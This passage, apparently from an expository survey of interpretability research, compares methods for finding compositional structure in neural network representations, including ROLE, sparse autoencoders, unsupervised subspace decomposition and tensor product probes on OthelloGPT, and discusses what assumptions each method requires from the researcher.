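ROLE numbers these roles but doesn't interpret them, so Soulos and colleagues studied the assignments for the training commands and wrote 47 rules by hand to explain them. The rules predict every role correctly in 98.7% of commands, in both the training and the test set. In "jump around left after walk thrice", for example, "left" gets role 8 because it is the last word before "after", and "thrice" gets role 46 because it is the last word of the command. Role 30 is assigned only to "and", and role 17 occurs only in commands with "after", so the decoder can use these two roles to determine how many actions to output and in what order.

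Probably no one would have proposed this scheme. In a command without "and", "after" or a repetition, role 46 goes to the action word instead. The rules are simple individually but hard to grasp together. Soulos and colleagues suggest that this untidiness might help explain why networks of this type generalise badly to commands unlike those in training.

They also performed constituent surgery on the GRU's vectors. When they replaced "opposite" with "around" in the vector for "jump opposite left", the decoder produced the actions for "jump around left". Even long series of such edits usually worked. If, under the handwritten rules, replacing one word changed the roles of others, they updated those roles too, so the edits tested those rules as well as the learned scheme.

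The researchers needed only 47 rules to assign the roles, which is good evidence that ROLE found a regularity in the GRU. ROLE reads the whole command, so its roles might encode almost anything. With a separate role for every word in every context, the formula would be a lookup table, which could need as many as 151,688 rules, one for each word in the SCAN commands.

ROLE also did poorly on vectors that may have had little structure. Soulos and colleagues tested it on four systems that turn English sentences into vectors. For InferSent, ROLE's error was only 7% lower than that of a formula that ignores word order, and for Skip-thought, the formula fitted better. They concluded that the results gave no evidence of compositional structure in these systems.

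### Sparse autoencoders and binding

With ROLE, researchers still have to assume that the words are the fillers. Those who want to avoid even that assumption often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's vectors. Its first layer turns a vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its second layer multiplies each active (nonzero) latent by its own learned direction and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a latent and gives it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

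Researchers don't have to say in advance what a sparse autoencoder's latents mean, but the method does assume a form for the representation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracts features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, assumes that sparse sums of unknown feature vectors can explain the model's activation vectors. Because a sum has no order, it is difficult to capture binding, meaning which item fills which role.

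Suppose a model codes the octopus as [1, 0] and the fish as [0, 1], and represents a sentence by writing the eater's code followed by the code of the animal eaten. "The octopus ate the fish" is then [1, 0, 0, 1], and "the fish ate the octopus" is [0, 1, 1, 0]. A sparse autoencoder could use four latents, one each for octopus as eater, fish as eater, octopus as eaten and fish as eaten. These distinguish the two sentences, but the two octopus latents have orthogonal directions, [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 0]. The list of latents doesn't show that both stand for the same animal, or that shifting any eater's code two places gives the code for the same animal as eaten. The autoencoder could produce the same kind of list for a model that used four unrelated vectors.

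In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a model that represents an ordered pair as x + Ay, where x and y are sparse sums of vectors from a set of m features and the matrix A marks the second position. If A is random, a good dictionary-learning algorithm is likely to find 2m features, one copy of each original feature for each position. They call these duplicates "echo features". Anyone who knew A could sort the copies into pairs, but the algorithm isn't designed to find A. They present this as an idealised case and leave open how far real networks behave this way.

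They also describe how a researcher may overlook a latent entirely. A latent for one of the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found in LLaMA could be active on all sorts of names and places, so someone looking for a shared topic in the texts wouldn't find one.

The length of the list also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the analyst chooses it without knowing how many features the model has. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a longer list gives finer categories, until every direction in the data has its own. In the octopus code, two animals in two roles make four sentences, if an animal can eat its own kind. Four latents, one per sentence, reconstruct them all perfectly with only one active at a time, whereas noun-and-role pairs need two. A rule that rewards sparsity therefore favours whole sentences. But once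 there are many nouns, whole sentences need far more latents than pairs do, so a shorter list favours pairs. The analyst's choice of length can thus affect whether a model seems to represent sentences as wholes or in parts.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the template "the … will … the …", for example, the subject is always the first noun. Selection is also unreliable if its result depends on chance. In a paper cited by Zhang and McCoy, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

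### Finding subspaces without labels

A variable has only one value at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". Huang and Hahn (2025) use this fact in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* to look for variables without specifying them in advance. They expect a network to put mutually exclusive features in the same subspace and independent groups of features in orthogonal subspaces.

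Their method rotates the model's vectors and cuts them into blocks. Within each block, it measures the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour, then adjusts the rotation to make these distances smaller. If two blocks still share more information than a fixed threshold, the method merges them.

The slanted letter code illustrates why this can work. Along the first unit, the nine pairs of letters have nine different values, from −1.0 for AC to 1.8 for CA. Along the direction [0.8, 0.6], they have only the values 1, 2 and 3, so each pair shares its value with two others and the distance to its nearest neighbour is zero. The same is true of the second letter's direction. A search for small distances would therefore find the two slanted directions without assuming that the vectors encode letters.

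Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already worked out how the model performs certain tasks. In five tests, they changed one piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a single subspace. On their scale, 0 means the effect is spread evenly and values near 1 mean it is concentrated. They consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder and 0.21 for random subspaces.

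These figures come from the settings that did best on the tests. The known variables therefore helped to choose the partition, which weakens the case that it is independent of human categories. Huang and Hahn also ran the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, for which they had no detailed map of this kind. They gave the model an input falsely stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, so it could answer either from the text or from what it had learned in training. Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted only the learned answer, and replacing another, 64-dimensional subspace disrupted only the answer from the text.

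To label a subspace, they collected inputs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction within it and looked for what those inputs share. In GPT-2, one subspace seemed to hold the current word, and others the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. They found no clear meaning for some of the small subspaces. They acknowledge that real subspaces may not be at right angles to each other, and that starting with blocks of at least 32 dimensions probably misses variables that take few values.

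On the question of constituents, the method has the same main limitation as sparse autoencoders. It could put the eater and the animal eaten in separate subspaces, but it wouldn't connect the fish in one subspace with the fish in the other.

### Connecting the separate directions

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, look for this missing connection in OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Earlier work found that linear probes can read the board's state from the model's vectors. This takes 192 directions, because each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece, or hold the opponent's piece.

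Lee and colleagues replaced the 192 directions with a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three states, and a map that binds squares to states. Their probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. When they replaced one square-and-state product in the model's vectors, OthelloGPT's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of the game require. The square vectors also formed a curved surface that follows the rows and columns of the board, although the probe was not given any information about which squares are neighbours.

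If each square has 64 numbers, the probe can give every square its own dimension, and it then only restates the linear probes. The evidence for shared structure is therefore the success of the smaller version and the layout of the squares. The researchers supplied the squares and their states. A version with separate vectors for rows and columns worked about as well, which raises the kind of problem Cummins described, since two ways of dividing up the board passed the same tests. Counting parameters would favour the version with squares, because the version with rows and columns needs more (65,670), but this works as a selection rule only if the researcher adopts it before comparing the results.

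Zhang and McCoy used the same idea to explain why several interpretability methods succeed. They fitted the tensor product formula to a model's vectors for sentences of the form "the … will … the …" and used the fitted formula to calculate what each method should find.

- Analogies: subtracting one sentence's vector from another's should leave the difference between two words in one role. Differences calculated from the formula predicted the vectors of other sentences at least as well as differences between the model's own vectors.
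- Probes: reversing the formula's transformation, unbinding a role and comparing the result with the word vectors gives a linear probe. These probes mostly matched trained ones. On networks that copy and reverse lists, they also did worse at the positions where trained probes did worse.
- Sparse autoencoders: the formula yields one latent for each pairing of a word with a role. In GPT-OSS, these latents were more active when their pairing was present 99.92% of the time, compared with 97.94% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.
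- Activation patching, which replaces a model's vector at one token and layer with the vector from another input: patches calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effects as real ones, with correlations of at least 0.9998 in three language models.

If this is right, the successes of these methods aren't four independent discoveries. The latents "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" could both come from a single vector for "linguist", combined with a different role in each.

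But all four methods (analogies, probes, latents and patches) would also succeed on a model with an unrelated vector for each pairing of word and role. As with DISCOVER, the formula can imitate such a model if it has enough dimensions. In the patching test, Zhang and McCoy gave it enough, with 128 dimensions per word and four per role for sentences that use 82 nouns and verbs in three roles. The formula did generalise to withheld pairings in one test, but they describe that test as exploratory. They also supplied the roles by hand.

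### What the researcher still has to supply

| Method | Needs no proposed structure? | Could have failed? | Selects among rivals by a fixed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree reconstruction error | No, it needs the trees | Yes, if the combination rule is restricted | Only if someone supplies rival trees |
| ROLE | Needs no roles, but takes words as fillers | Yes, and it did little for sentence encoders | Yes, the best fit with up to 50 roles |
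| Sparse autoencoder | Needs no labels, but assumes sums of directions | Hardly, if the list is long enough | Partly, since the analyst sets the length |
| Huang and Hahn's subspaces | Needs no variables, but assumes exclusive values and right angles | Yes | Partly, since known variables guided the settings |

Every method that works without a hypothesis about roles relies on one about the units of analysis, which may be words, directions or subspaces, and a person still has to interpret the result.

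One can defend having to propose a structure first as a normal part of measurement. Vegner and colleagues describe how psychologists study memory, which they can't observe directly, by defining it as recall from a list. Good recall is then evidence of memory, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the test is connected to the concept. Choosing the list doesn't make memory the psychologist's invention. Likewise, choosing the units in interpretability doesn't make them the researcher's invention, as long as the assumption about them can fail. And since Andreas showed that a method with no restrictions finds structure everywhere, it can't be an objection to a method merely that it has restrictions.

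The opposing argument is that the assumption is often about the point in dispute. A sparse autoencoder has separate directions for the fish as eater and the fish as eaten, whether or not the model combines a single fish vector with two roles. These directions are therefore no evidence about which format the model uses. The people who interpret them add another bias, because they tend to find categories they already have words for. For example, a latent that picks out verbs like "drench" because they specify an end state could easily be labeled "words about water".

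Both arguments are right about some cases. An assumption about units does little harm when the question is about something else. For example, Huang and Hahn's assumption of right angles doesn't decide in advance whether Qwen handles remembered facts and stated facts separately. But the assumption of separate directions does real harm when the question is whether a model reuses the same constituent in different roles. The bias in interpretation is less serious if researchers turn the interpretation into predictions, as Soulos and colleagues did when they checked their 47 rules on test commands and used them to plan edits.

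ROLE therefore comes closest to meeting the requirement in Cummins's argument, although it selects only among schemes that bind words to roles. It also needs a single vector for the whole input, so Soulos and colleagues couldn't apply it directly to transformers, where they thought it might find more structure than in the sentence encoders. McCoy and colleagues have since fitted their formula to the vectors of individual tokens in GPT-OSS, using roles they chose. A role learner could in principle find the roles instead, and testing it on word-role pairings withheld from fitting would show whether those roles were more than a lookup table.
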